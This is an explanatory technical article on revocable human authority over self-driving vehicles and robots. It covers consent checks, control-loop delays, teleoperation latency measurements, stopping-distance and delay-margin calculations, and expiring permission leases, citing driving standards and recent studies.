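# Revocable human authority over self-driving vehicles and robots: consent checks, delay and safe stops

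## Human permission, control loops and safe stops: the basic ideas

Revocable human authority over a moving machine means that a person who has allowed a self-driving vehicle or robot to act can withdraw that permission, and the machine then stops or hands over control within a known time. Some form of it is provided by emergency stop buttons, parking features that run only while someone holds down a key, drivers who take back the wheel, and staff in remote operations centres. They all share the engineering problem of delay. A computer program that needs a person's approval can wait for it, but a car or robot is often still moving, balancing or carrying something while it waits.

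Suppose a robotaxi is travelling at 30 miles per hour, or about 13 metres per second, with two passengers in the back and nobody in the driver's seat. A supervisor in an operations centre sees on the car's cameras that it is heading for a street full of fire hoses, and withdraws permission for it to continue. What has to happen next, in what order, and how fast?

The picture on the supervisor's screen is slightly out of date because the car has to encode it and send it over a mobile network, and the workstation has to decode it. The order to stop then travels back over the same network. The car's software has to confirm that the order came from someone entitled to give it, drop its current plan and compute a new one that ends in a stop, preferably outside a junction. Then the car has to brake. The *revocation time* is the interval from the supervisor's decision until the car is in a safe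 state, so it includes the supervisor's hand movement and the braking as well as the network delay.

The acceptable delay between a person's order and the car's response depends on the road. The authority is revocable in practice when someone can state an upper limit for this delay and show that the car keeps to it. The car also needs a rule for what to do when no order arrives, because it may be unable to tell whether the supervisor is satisfied or the connection has failed.

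### Loops inside loops

A control loop is a cycle of measuring, comparing and correcting. A thermostat measures the temperature of a room, compares it with the setting, switches the heating on or off, and measures again. *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (Shi, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) describes driving automation as a cycle with three stages. In the "sense" stage, the software works out where the car is, what surrounds it and where other road users are likely to go. In the "plan" stage, it chooses a behaviour such as waiting or overtaking, then a path, then a speed along that path. In the "act" stage, controllers turn the plan into steering, throttle and braking.

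Vehicles and robots run several such cycles at different speeds, one inside another. The outermost is the task loop, which runs every few seconds to minutes and makes choices such as which street to take or which shelf to visit next. Inside it, the motion-planning loop computes a new path and speed for the next stretch of movement about ten times a second. The innermost is the actuator loop, which adjusts motor torque, brake pressure or steering angle every few milliseconds so that the machine follows the path.

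*Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the standard vocabulary published by the engineering society SAE International, makes a related division of driving into strategic effort (planning the trip), tactical effort (manoeuvring in traffic) and operational effort (split-second corrections). The *dynamic driving task* covers only the tactical and operational parts, which are steering, controlling speed, watching the road and responding to it. It excludes choosing the destination. This matters for consent because a person can keep full authority over where a car goes while having none over how it gets through the next junction.

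In several published designs, low-level control runs faster than decision-making. The small test vehicle in *A Hardware-Partitioned micro-ROS Mini-Vehicle for Operator-Supervised Neural Driving* (2026) makes a driving decision every 100 milliseconds, resends the latest one every 20, and corrects its speed and steering every 10. The drone in *Muninn* (2026) also replans every 100 milliseconds and sends out position targets every 10. Decisions can be slower in heavy machinery. The wheeled loader in *A Safe and Efficient Control Strategy for a Weakly Instrumented Wheeled Loader* (2026) gets a new speed and steering command every 250 milliseconds, and its low-level controller works through 25 steps on each one. For cars, *Beyond Planning* (2026) allows its driving system 50 milliseconds per cycle, of which perception uses about 16. *Self driving algorithm for an active four wheel drive racecar*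 (2025) puts a human driver's steering at about 10 hertz (cycles per second), compared with 100 or more for the electronics that control a car's stability.

Between updates, an inner loop usually keeps following the last outside instruction. The small test vehicle is deliberately designed so that its steering loop keeps running even if the camera stream, the Wi-Fi link and the computer that makes the driving decisions all stall. The vehicle goes to a safe stop once its inputs are too old. But an instruction can quickly become outdated. The *Beyond Planning* tests slowed perception to 5 updates a second, with a lag of 0.1 seconds. Performance collapsed when the controller only held its last command between updates, but the same network with a fast correcting path kept its driving score and drifted only slightly further from its line.

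A *consent check* is a point at which a machine may act, or go on acting, only if a person's permission is present. Whether it can work depends largely on which control loop it is in. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of safety methods for robots and other physical AI systems, separates high-level reasoning, which may tolerate a variable delay, from more urgent functions such as balance, braking, force control and collision response, which need predictable execution on the machine itself. A person can approve a route but not each correction of brake pressure. How far human approval can extend into the faster inner loops depends on the delay it adds.

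### Who is driving, and what counts as a safe stop

An *automated driving system* (ADS) is the hardware and software that performs the whole dynamic driving task while it is engaged. SAE International grades driving automation from level 0 to 5. Of these, levels 2 to 4 matter for human authority on today's roads.

- At level 2 the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver watches the road and supervises throughout.
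- At level 3 an ADS does all the driving under limited conditions, and a person in reserve must take over on request.
- At level 4 the ADS, again under limited conditions, also copes with its own failures and needs nobody to take over.

Those limiting conditions (roads, speeds, weather) make up the *operational design domain*.

*Fallback* is what a system does when it can no longer continue its normal operation, for instance after a sensor failure or at the edge of its domain. At level 3 it begins with a *takeover request*, a warning to a person in the vehicle to resume driving. SAE International calls this a "request to intervene" and expects the ADS to keep driving for at least several seconds afterwards. At level 4 the ADS must be able to bring itself to a *minimal risk condition*, a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. The manoeuvre for reaching it is a *minimal-risk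 stop*, which may end on the shoulder or in the lane, depending on the failure and the road. The United Nations rules of 2026 use the phrase "mitigated risk condition" instead, as does the guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulations.

Stopping is not always safe. A robot may be balancing, supporting a person or holding something hot, and *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* lists controlled retreat, stable support and safe unloading as better endings in such cases. Handing back control immediately can also be unsafe in a car. In SAE International's scheme, level 2 and level 3 systems disengage immediately when the person asks, but a level 4 system may delay. One of SAE's examples is a car in a high-speed convoy, with gaps too small for a human driver to manage, which must leave the convoy first. This is a good reason to require a bounded revocation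 time rather than an instant one. However, the driving software then determines when it gives up control, which is tolerable only if something outside that software limits the wait. A *runtime monitor*, which is a simple, separately checked component that watches the main controller and can replace its commands, can enforce that limit.

*Remote assistance* is information or advice from a person outside the vehicle, which the ADS acts on or rejects while it keeps driving. *Remote driving* is direct control of steering, braking or speed by a person outside the vehicle. Shi and colleagues classify input to the sense or plan stage as assistance, and only input that goes straight to the act stage as driving. A remote operator with a steering wheel and pedals may therefore still be assisting, if the car treats the operator's movements as hints about how to interpret the scene.

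The supervisor's order to the robotaxi does not fit neatly into these terms, but its label matters less than whether the car has to obey. SAE International defines remote assistance as help with continuing a trip, and advice that a car may reject cannot revoke anything. Shi and colleagues include deactivating a defective vehicle in their definition of remote assistance, but they also cite a proposal by Wolf and others (2025) for a separate class, "remote intervention", which covers releasing a vehicle to start, ordering a safe stop and switching off the ADS.

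Whether a design is good enough depends on its *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the first international regulation for fully driverless systems, which the UN's vehicle-rules forum adopted on 24 June 2026, takes this approach. Manufacturers must show that their systems pose no unreasonable safety risk.

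### Four meanings of continuous consent

"Continuous human consent" can mean at least four different things, and they come apart when the person says nothing.

| Form of consent | What the person does | What silence means |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before each action | Agrees to a particular action before it begins | Stop: the action does not begin |
| Permission lease | Renews a short permission again and again | Stop, once the current period runs out |
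| Standing veto | Watches, and objects if necessary | Continue |
| Mission consent | Agrees beforehand to a task with fixed limits | Continue, until the task ends or the machine reaches a limit |

In SAE International's example of approval before an action, a level 4 car stops because an object in its lane looks too large to drive over. A remote assistant sees through the car's cameras that the object is an empty bag and tells the car to proceed. If the assistant doesn't answer, the car stays where it is. This default works when the car is already stopped, but a car that needs approval while moving also needs a rule for what to do while it waits.

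A *permission lease* is permission that expires after a short, fixed period unless someone renews it. The simplest related example is a parking feature that runs only while the driver, standing outside, holds down a button on the key fob. If a dog runs into the car's path, the driver releases the button and the car stops. Some level 2 cars allow more time between signs of supervision, and brake to a full stop if the driver gives none. In computer security, "usage control" re-evaluates a permission while someone is using a resource, whereas older schemes decided only once, before access. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) extends usage control to AI agents. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* applies similar ideas to robots. Permissions, like estimates of position, are valid only for a limited time, and a machine whose authorisation is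 out of date should lose the abilities that depended on it but still be able to brake and balance.

A *heartbeat* is a message sent at regular intervals to show that a sender or a link is still working. It resembles a lease renewal but proves less, because a workstation can keep sending heartbeats after its operator has left the room.

Under a standing veto, the machine carries on until someone objects. The robotaxi's supervisor holds one, and so do passengers in a driverless car with an emergency stop lever. A veto adds no delay to ordinary driving because the vehicle doesn't wait for a person, but it depends on that person's attention and on the connection. A heartbeat signal guards against a lost connection, because the vehicle can stop treating silence as assent when the signal fails. Shi and colleagues count a safe and comfortable stop after a lost connection among the vehicle's own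 safeguards. To guard against inattention, the design must also require the supervisor to do something from time to time, which turns the veto into a lease.

In mission consent, a person approves the whole mission before it starts. A dispatcher who sends a driverless shuttle round a campus has in effect agreed to every turn of the wheel without seeing any of them. Only the limits on route, hours, speed and weather restrict what the dispatcher has agreed to. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns against checking this clearance only at start-up, because the assumptions behind it can fail during the run. A robot cleared for an empty workspace may have to slow down when a person walks in, and may lose its clearance altogether when a safety-relevant sensor fails.

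The debate about autonomous weapons produced a similar list. *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) reports three policies that Amoroso and Tamburrini proposed in 2020. Under "boxed autonomy", a person confines the system to an operational box, which is close to mission consent. Under "denied autonomy", a person controls every critical event, much like approval before each action. Under "supervised autonomy", people watch at all times and intervene when required, which is a standing veto. None of these matches the lease, the only one of the four forms in which a machine operating normally stops because a person has stopped signalling.

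An operator can combine these forms of permission. A robotaxi service might require a dispatcher's consent for a mission, give remote staff a veto, and require approval for unusual manoeuvres. It then needs a rule for whose decision prevails when people disagree.

### Why revocability matters, and when control is meaningful

Accountability is one reason to want authority that a person can take back. Calvert, Johnsen and George (2024), in *Designing automated vehicle and traffic systems towards meaningful human control*, treat control as a precondition of responsibility, so nobody should have to answer for a machine they could not influence. They adopt four "responsibility gaps" from Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021). There may be no human whom others can fairly blame for an outcome. Citizens may get no explanation for a public agency's decision. People may become less able to explain their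 own behaviour to one another. Those who design or use a system may not see, or not feel, their obligations for what it does. A stop control helps mainly with the first gap, blame, and only where the person had a real chance to use it. Calvert and colleagues also mention Danaher's suggestion that human responsibility may not be necessary, and reply that this is not how the world currently works, least of all in traffic.

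The more practical reason to make permission revocable is that people can then correct errors. They grant permission based on beliefs about the machine and the road, which go out of date when a sensor drifts, an update changes the software or a street closes. If nobody can withdraw permission, it stays in force until the mission ends, even when those beliefs are wrong. Cyclists and pedestrians are also exposed to the risk, usually without having agreed to it. Someone who can stop the vehicle can at least act on their behalf, though whose consent should count is a separate question.

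A person can have a stop button and still lack *meaningful human control*, a phrase that comes from the debate on autonomous weapons. Calvert uses it for control that humans can exert even when they are not operating the system. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) set two conditions for it. *Tracking* requires the system's behaviour to respond to human reasons and intentions, such as the wish not to injure anyone. *Tracing* requires at least one person involved in the system's design or operation to understand what it can do and their own moral responsibility for it.

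Calvert and colleagues point to serious crashes in which drivers had operational control, meaning they could reach the steering and brakes, but not meaningful control. They cite takeover times ranging from two to 26 seconds. *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) blames the way the market has changed the driver's job: drivers now monitor opaque systems with little training, yet are legally and morally expected to stay constantly vigilant. For robots, *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* calls for control that is "effective rather than nominal", and notes that an emergency button protects little when the operator lacks the information, training, physical access or time to use it.

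Control also does not require anyone in the vehicle. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) describes a shift from constant monitoring at level 2 to remote support at level 4, where control depends on how well the machine and staff divide the work. A designer or a control-centre employee can satisfy the tracing condition as well as a driver can.

This breadth means that a system can have meaningful control without revocable authority, or the reverse. A vehicle might meet both conditions for meaningful control through careful design and clear lines of responsibility, yet give nobody a way to stop it mid-trip. A supervisor watching twenty screens might have a perfectly reliable stop button but lack meaningful control. The two properties therefore need different tests. Revocation can be timed, but assessing meaningful control requires evidence about people. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate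 Meaningful Human Control* (2026) reports a driving-simulator study that sought such evidence. Participants faced safety-critical situations while overtaking on a two-way road, under two ways of dividing control between driver and automation. The study compared measurements of drivers' behaviour with their own reports of how much control they had, to find out how far the two agreed.

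## How long a consent check takes and which decisions can wait for it

The delay in a consent check runs from an event on the road to the machine's response to a person's answer. For a remotely supervised car, such as the robotaxi above, it consists of the time needed to capture and encode video, send it to the operations centre (the uplink), display it, let the person read it and decide, send the answer back (the downlink), validate it on board, and move the steering or brakes.

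### What each part costs

Engineers often report only the "glass-to-glass" delay, from an event in front of the camera lens to its appearance on the operator's screen, which covers about half of the round trip. In *End-to-End Latency Measurement Methodology for Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation*, Provost, Hawlader and colleagues (2026) timed both directions on a research car in a Luxembourg car park. To time the steering command's trip to the car, they fixed one motion sensor to the operator's steering wheel and another to the car's, and synchronised the two by GPS. To time the picture's trip back, they put a small lamp in front of the car's camera and a light detector on the operator's screen. On a commercial 5G network, the whole loop took 499 milliseconds (ms) on average, excluding the time a person needs to think.

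| Part of the loop | Average time |
|---|---|
| Camera | about 120 ms (estimate) |
| Preparing the video for sending | 39 ms |
| Uplink | 15 ms |
| Processing the video at the workstation | 11 ms |
| Waiting for the screen to refresh | 8 ms |
| Reading the operator's wheel and preparing the command | 15 ms |
| Downlink | 10 ms |
| Processing the command in the car | 10 ms |
| Moving the steering | about 270 ms (estimate) |

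The network accounts for only 25 of the 499 ms. The camera and the steering account for nearly 400 ms, but the researchers estimated both figures by subtracting everything they could measure from the total. The car was also standing still, which makes the network delay look shorter than it would be in a moving car. A car's brakes may also respond faster or slower than its steering.

Better equipment shortens the delay considerably. In *TeleMultiStream* (2026), a video system for remotely operated robots, using the encoding hardware more efficiently cut the average encoding time from about 20 ms to 4 ms, and the typical delay from camera to screen was 60 to 66 ms. *Network Optimization Aspects of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a car that an operator drove from about 150 kilometres away over a private 5G network. The round trip took about 30 ms on the network and about 120 ms including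 software and actuators. By contrast, *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* (2025), an earlier evaluation of the Luxembourg car, found that the steering could lag its commands by up to 750 ms and concluded that the system was safe only below 20 kilometres per hour.

Checking an approved manoeuvre against the current scene adds at least one cycle of the car's motion-planning loop, or about 100 ms at ten plans per second.

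### Why the worst case matters more than the median

Delays on mobile networks can be much longer than these figures, which are averages or medians (half of the measurements are above the median). For *Teleoperating Autonomous Vehicles over Commercial 5G Networks* (2025), Fezeu, Carpenter and colleagues drove loops of four to six kilometres through Minneapolis about 70 times, while the car sent camera recordings to a nearby server. With one uncompressed front camera, the median network delay per picture was 73.5 ms, but 8.7% of the pictures took more than half a second. With three cameras, the delay at one point climbed from 0.1 to 4 seconds, and such episodes could last more than 30 seconds.

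Late pictures come in clusters. When the car moves from one base station to the next, the connection may slow down for a while, and pictures queue in the car's send buffer. Compressing them with a modern video format lowered image quality somewhat, but only about 0.5% of the pictures then took longer than 100 ms in total. Commands to the car are tiny and travel faster, with a median of 17 ms, but only 64% of them met the industry's 20 ms target.

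A safety calculation has to use the worst-case delay of a consent check, because a supervisor withdraws permission once, at a moment that depends on what is happening on the road. If that moment falls in a half-minute when checks are slow, a low median delay over the past hour does not protect the passengers.

Delay on a public mobile network has no maximum, however, because the connection can fail altogether. Designers therefore have to set a time limit, measured by the car's own clock, after which the car treats the answer as missing and does something safe without it. A limit of half a second on each picture would have discarded one in twelve of the uncompressed pictures in Minneapolis, but a longer limit lets the car travel further on old information.

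### The person takes longest

Human decisions take seconds. In the experiments for *Actual Achieved Gain and Optimal Perceived Gain* (2025), people were already attending to the drive, but they still took up to 3.5 seconds on average to decide whether to accept an automated vehicle's suggestion and press a key.

Remote operators often know nothing about a vehicle's situation when a request for help arrives. *Human-Centered Design and Evaluation of a Workplace for the Remote Assistance* (2023) reports a study in which 34 people with engineering or technical qualifications acted as remote operators for driverless shuttle buses. When a bus stopped at a puddle because its software misinterpreted the reflections, participants took an average of six to seven seconds to accept the request, then 29 to 34 seconds to look at the scene and give clearance. Plotting a way round a parked vehicle or choosing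 a new route took 45 to 54 seconds after acceptance. Participants were about seven seconds slower when they had to do a harder memory task at the same time than when they had an easier one. The buses had already stopped, so nobody was in danger during these delays.

Sharing an operator among vehicles adds waiting time. *Introducing ROADS* (2025), a comparison of ways to guide automated vehicles through road works, found that operators attended to requests later and missed more of them as the number of vehicles rose.

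Five seconds is therefore a reasonable assumption for an attentive supervisor with a simple question, and an optimistic one for anybody else. The distance that a vehicle needs in order to stop after a delay follows from a standard formula, which Or (2026), in *Silent Failures in Physical AI*, uses as a test of whether a machine may go ahead:

d = v·τ + v²/(2a) + margin

Here v is the speed, τ (tau) is the total delay before braking begins, and a is the deceleration. The robot covers a distance of v·τ before it starts braking and v²/(2a) while braking. In Or's example, a warehouse robot moves at 1.2 metres per second, has a delay of 0.25 seconds, brakes at 1.6 metres per second squared and keeps a margin of 0.2 metres, so it needs 0.95 metres of clear floor. If a pallet blocks the view and the robot can rely on only 0.8 metres, it must not proceed, regardless of its planning software's confidence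 level.

The same calculation is less reassuring for a car. The table assumes a five-second decision, firm braking at 5 metres per second squared and no margin. It uses network delays of 150 and 250 ms each way. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that Waymo gave these figures for its domestic and overseas staff, respectively.

| Speed | Network delay each way | Travelled before any response | Braking distance | Total |
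|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13.4 m/s (30 mph) | 150 ms | 71 m | 18 m | 89 m |
| 13.4 m/s (30 mph) | 250 ms | 74 m | 18 m | 92 m |
| 30 m/s (67 mph) | 150 ms | 159 m | 90 m | 249 m |
| 30 m/s (67 mph) | 250 ms | 165 m | 90 m | 255 m |

The operator's response time accounts for 67 of the 71 metres in the top row. At that speed, moving the operator to another continent adds less than three metres, while one extra second of thought adds thirteen. Network delay is normally this small, but a four-second stall like the one in Minneapolis would add 54 metres, making the network's share nearly as large as the operator's.

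Given the times from the shuttle-bus experiment, a car that kept driving at 30 mph while waiting for clearance would travel about half a kilometre. It makes much more sense for the car to stop before requesting clearance.

Withdrawing permission is quicker than granting it, because revocation time starts only once the supervisor has decided. Suppose the robotaxi's supervisor needs half a second to press a button, the downlink takes 150 ms, validation takes 100 ms, and the brakes respond as slowly as the steering did in Luxembourg. The car then starts braking after about one second and 14 metres. It stops 2.7 seconds and 18 metres later, so the revocation time is about 3.7 seconds. At 30 metres per second, the revocation time is about seven seconds, and the car covers 120 metres.

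### Why delay makes a feedback loop unstable

The longer the delay, the farther the machine travels before a person's single decision takes effect. When the person corrects the machine continuously, delay can also make it swing out of control.

An operator steering a car along a lane from video that is half a second old can overcorrect. If the car drifts left, the operator steers right. When the car is back in the middle of the lane, the video still shows it on the left, so the operator keeps steering right and overshoots. The correction for that overshoot also comes late, and if the operator reacts strongly enough, each swing is wider than the one before.

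Control engineers work out how much delay a loop can tolerate from two quantities. The *crossover frequency* is the frequency at which the loop's gain falls to one, and it roughly marks the fastest errors that the loop can still correct. Its unit is radians per second, and a full cycle is 2π radians. The *phase margin* is how much further the corrections could lag at that frequency, as an angle within the cycle, before they started to feed the error instead of opposing it. A delay of τ seconds adds a lag of τ times the frequency. The longest tolerable extra delay is therefore:

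delay margin = phase margin (in radians) / crossover frequency

A phase margin of 45 degrees is 0.785 radians, or one eighth of a cycle. For a slow loop with a crossover of 2 radians per second, one cycle lasts 3.1 seconds and the delay margin is 0.39 seconds. For a loop ten times faster, at 20 radians per second, the delay margin is 39 ms. If the delay equals the margin, the oscillations never die out, so a usable design has to keep the delay well below it.

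The Luxembourg car's half-second loop would already be too slow for the 2-radian example. An operator can compensate by steering more gently or driving more slowly, which lowers the crossover frequency. But with the same phase margin, a delay of five seconds requires a crossover below 0.16 radians per second, where one cycle lasts 40 seconds. Someone who needs five seconds for each answer cannot keep a car in its lane, but could sensibly adjust things that change over several minutes, such as a delivery schedule.

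This problem arises when a machine needs a new approval for every correction. A single approval only delays a manoeuvre, so it does not cause the problem.

Khalil and Kwon (2026), in *Nonlinear Performance Degradation of Vision-Based Teleoperation under Network Latency*, produced the effect without any human. In their simulation, an automatic lane-keeping program on a remote computer steered a car at 30 kilometres per hour using only the delayed camera stream. They did 30 runs at each setting, 180 in all.

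| Delay added to the video | Measured video delay | Delay added to commands | Runs completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 62 ms | none | 100% |
| 75 ms | 136 ms | none | 93% |
| 150 ms | 211 ms | none | 50% |
| 225 ms | 287 ms | none | 37% |
| 150 ms | about 211 ms | 75 ms | 30% |
| 225 ms | about 287 ms | 100 ms | 10% |

The car handled an added delay of 75 ms but failed in half of the runs at 150 ms, with the widening swings that the theory predicts. The paper places the threshold between 150 and 225 ms of added delay, but the measured delays were about 60 ms longer. The program's settings also never changed, whereas a human driver would have slowed down.

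### How people drive with a delay

The most often quoted delay limit for remote driving is 300 ms. It comes from a simulator experiment that Stefan Neumeier and colleagues published in 2019. *Enabling Teleoperated Driving in Everyday's Traffic Scenarios* (Neumeier, 2023) gives the details. Twenty-eight people drove a slalom around pylons, followed a winding road and parked between two vehicles. The researchers added a constant delay of 0, 150 or 300 ms *in each direction*, or up to 600 ms for the round trip, and the equipment added another 67 ms.

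On the slalom, the typical speed fell from 20 kilometres per hour without added delay to 18 with the small delay and 15 with the large one, and the drivers turned the wheel further. On the winding road, the small delay made little difference, while the large one made people slower and less steady. In the parking task, at about 4 kilometres per hour, delay had no significant effect. The drivers rated their overall workload at 4.5 without added delay, 7.5 with the small delay and 13 with the large one. Neumeier concludes that a round trip below 300 ms is sufficient for skilled and trained operators, but calls the results "first tendencies".

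The 300 ms figure has since been quoted without its context. It can mean the larger delay in each direction or the recommended ceiling for the round trip, which differ by a factor of two. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites the study when it states that 300 ms can make remote driving dangerous, and then lists the companies' one-way delays. But the experiment measured lane keeping, speed and workload in a simulator, and most of those companies' staff advise vehicles rather than drive them. The senator's office also notes that no research or federal standard has identified a dangerous delay for remote assistance. Some other quoted limits have even weaker support. Provost and colleagues quote one (worse performance from 100 ms, unacceptable from 500 ms) that comes from a 2002 paper on multiplayer computer games.

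A newer experiment suggests that people can cope with longer delays at low speed, though they work harder. In *Driving Through the Network* (2026), Trautmannsheimer, Azab and Diermeyer had 25 people drive a simulated car past construction sites, rolling obstacles and pedestrians. Their system already had a delay of 413 ms, and they added 100 or 300 ms, for totals of roughly 500 to 700 ms. They also varied the video quality.

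With the longer delay, drivers reversed the direction of the steering wheel more often, a sign of constant small corrections. Average speed was a little over 20 kilometres per hour and hardly changed. With 300 ms of added delay and the better of the two degraded video settings, it stayed within 2 kilometres per hour of the best case. The estimated crash rate was 2.3 times as high with 300 ms of added delay as with 100 ms, but crashes were so rare that the result is compatible with anything from a 31% reduction to a more than sevenfold increase. I would not read this as evidence that 700 ms is safe, because the sample was far too small to settle that and driving was slow even in the best condition compared with the earlier study. The physiological results are also hard to use because the paper's table shows both the heart rate and the time between heartbeats going up, which cannot both be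 right.

The tolerable delay depends on speed and on how much steering the road requires, as expected from the delay margin, so none of these experiments gives a universal limit.

### The deadline rule

A decision can wait for a consent check only if the check's worst-case delay is shorter than the time left before the machine has to commit, and the approved plan is still valid when the approval arrives.

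For a car approaching an obstacle at distance D, the time left follows from the stopping formula:

time left = (D − v²/(2a) − margin) / v

A car travelling at 13.4 metres per second that detects a blocked lane 100 metres ahead has 5.7 seconds before it must start to brake, assuming the same braking as before and a margin of 5 metres. A check that takes 5.3 seconds fits with less than half a second to spare, so a network stall would make it too late. At half the speed, the car would have 13.5 seconds. At 30 metres per second, even with 200 metres of clear view, it has only 3.5 seconds, which is too little for a five-second check.

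If the person does not answer by the deadline, the car brakes. Their answer determines whether the car can continue without stopping, and the safety of the people in front of it does not depend on an answer arriving. This arrangement works only where stopping is safe.

The table applies the rule to six decisions. The times are rough and serve only to show the scale.

| Decision | Time left | Does a five-second check fit? | What a person can control instead, or as well |
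|---|---|---|---|
| Balance control in a walking robot | Tens of milliseconds | No | Limits on speed and load; an order to sit down safely |
| Emergency braking | Often less than two seconds | No | Whether the car may move off again afterwards |
| Lane change in traffic | A few seconds, until the gap closes | Rarely | Whether to change lanes at all, while the car picks the gap |
| Passing an obstacle | Open-ended once the car has stopped | Yes, if the car checks for oncoming traffic again before it moves | The path around the obstacle |
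| Choice of route | Tens of seconds to minutes before the turning | Usually | Roads and areas to avoid |
| Start of a mission | Open-ended | Yes | Destination, hours, weather and speed limits |

The lane change shows why the rule needs its second condition. An operator may answer within the deadline but approve a gap that another car has since filled. The checks that Or lists for a machine to make before it acts include "temporal validity", which covers whether its picture of the world is out of date. An approval should include the time of the scene it refers to, so that the car can check how old that scene is.

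Permission to proceed goes out of date much faster than an order to stop. If a "go" arrives late, the car may drive into the path of a lorry. A late "stop" usually still helps, although the car may stop in a worse place. Software that discards old messages should therefore set a shorter age limit for permissions than for stop orders.

### Showing the operator what will still be safe

Operators see the road as it was a moment earlier, but have to judge how it will be when their answer takes effect. *LAVQA* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system to help them do this. When the car is uncertain, it sends the operator a picture and a short question, such as whether it can turn before a pedestrian reaches the crossing. The right answer may change from "proceed" to "stop" within a moment.

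They start from a measure of safety that includes the delay. Let *a* be the action the operator chooses and τ the time from the car's question until it carries out the answer, thinking time included. Then S(a, τ) is the probability that the car, having taken action *a*, does not overlap with any obstacle at the moment of execution. The action is *(λ, τ)-safe* if

S(a, τ) > 1 − λ

where λ (lambda) is the collision risk that the designers are prepared to accept. With λ at 0.05, an action passes if the chance of avoiding a collision is above 95%. The same action can pass at a delay of 0.2 seconds and fail at two seconds, as the other vehicles will have moved and their positions will be harder to predict.

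The software computes the measure by predicting several possible movements for each obstacle, each with a probability, and calculating how likely the car is to collide at the delayed moment. It then divides the road into a grid and colours each cell by the highest collision probability for a car in that cell. The operator sees the grid laid over a view from above, with the dangerous areas in red. As the assumed delay grows, the red areas spread or shift. When the operator's answer arrives, the car's planner checks it again and rejects it if it is out of date or physically impossible.

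Xie and colleagues tested the idea in a driving simulator, with 100 trials for each combination of scenario, delay and method. They compared it with an operator who answered as if the car would obey at once.

| Scenario | Delay | Collisions without the measure | Collisions with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging | 200 ms | 100% | 16% |
| Merging | 300 ms | 100% | 37% |
| Merging | 400 ms | 100% | 66% |
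| Right turn | 200 ms | 81% | 9% |
| Right turn | 300 ms | 83% | 34% |
| Right turn | 400 ms | 97% | 73% |
| Left turn | 200 ms | 46% | 12% |
| Left turn | 300 ms | 49% | 16% |
| Left turn | 400 ms | 54% | 37% |

The measure works best for the right turn at 200 ms, where it reduces collisions ninefold. At 400 ms it prevents only about a quarter to a third of them. The researchers set up every trial as a conflict between two vehicles, so the percentages can't be applied to ordinary traffic. They also set λ at 0.3, which lets the car go ahead with a 30% risk of a collision. A lower value would probably have prevented more crashes but made the car wait more often.

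The operator in these trials was a program that compared the collision probability with the threshold, so the trials don't show whether people can read the coloured map correctly or quickly. The delays tested were network delays and included no time for a person to decide. The benefit was already shrinking fast at 400 ms, and even the fastest human decisions in the experiments above took several times that long. The measure is a good way to state the second condition of the deadline rule precisely. For a human operator who needs five seconds, it would probably mark most gaps in moving traffic as unsafe, and the car would have to choose the gap itself or wait.

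## Permission that expires unless a person renews it

A permission lease removes the delay from a consent check, because the machine already has permission when it acts. A person withdraws consent by not renewing the lease. But the machine also stops when renewals fail to arrive for another reason, such as a dropped connection.

### What a lease contains and how the machine uses it

Suppose the robotaxi's supervisor holds down a key. While the key is down, the workstation sends the car a new lease every 100 milliseconds (ms), and each lease lasts 300 ms.

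| Field | Example | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | This car, on its current route, at up to 30 mph | Permission to creep past a parked van would also cover a motorway |
| Start | On acceptance by the car | A permission meant for later could take effect now |
| Expiry | 300 ms after the start | Silence would count as consent |
| Sequence number | 48,211 | The car could accept an old permission a second time |
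| Issuer | The supervisor's workstation, with a digital signature | Anyone on the network could keep the car moving |

The car then works through the same steps again and again:

1. When a renewal arrives, the car checks the signature, scope and sequence number, and replaces the old lease with the new one.
2. In every control cycle, just before a command goes to the steering or brakes, a small program compares the expiry with the car's own clock.
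3. If the lease is still valid, the command goes through. If it has run out, or an explicit order to stop has arrived, the car begins its fallback.

*HearthNet* (2026), a design for AI agents that operate household devices, uses leases with similar fields and adds two version numbers, one for the recorded state of the home and one for the rules in force. The software in front of each device rejects any command whose lease is missing, expired, out of scope or tied to an outdated version. A car could use a version number the same way, so consent to one plan lapses when the planner replaces it.

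*Physical AI* (2026), a monograph by the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, describes a more detailed scheme for robots. A supervising program holds the lease, and each command has its own expiry, which depends on the age of the underlying sensor data. The robot acts only while both the lease and the command are valid, and it accepts only movements it can finish in the time left. New output from the AI model that plans the movements cannot renew the lease. Once the lease expires, a late renewal does not restore it, and the supervising program must apply again with up-to-date information about the robot. The monograph does not report a test of the scheme.

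### Why the check has to happen on the machine

If a car instead had to check its permission with the operations centre in every planning cycle, each round trip would take as long as three cycles at the delay Waymo reports for its domestic staff. More seriously, a car with a broken connection would get no answer, and a broken connection is one of the main situations the lease has to cover.

Comparing a permission's expiry time with a clock takes almost no time, and even a much more elaborate local check is fairly quick. In *Faramesh*, Fatmi (2026) timed a program that compares each action of a software agent with 256 rules and records the decision. On one workstation, this took a median of 2.24 ms, and no more than 9.61 ms for 95% of decisions. The program also refused or postponed the action in all 200 trials in which the check timed out or a kill switch was on. Fatmi works for the company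 that develops the program, and the tests involved software tools rather than robots. A check of nearly 10 ms would fit into a car's planning cycle but would use almost all of a cycle in a 100-hertz steering loop, so the steering loop should only have to compare the expiry time with the clock.

### Clock errors and old messages

If the workstation writes the expiry as a time of day, the lease depends on two clocks agreeing. If the car's clock is two seconds slow, a 300 ms lease lasts 2.3 seconds, and a car moving at 30 metres per second travels an extra 60 metres before the lease expires. If the clock is half a second fast, every lease has already expired when it arrives, and the car never moves.

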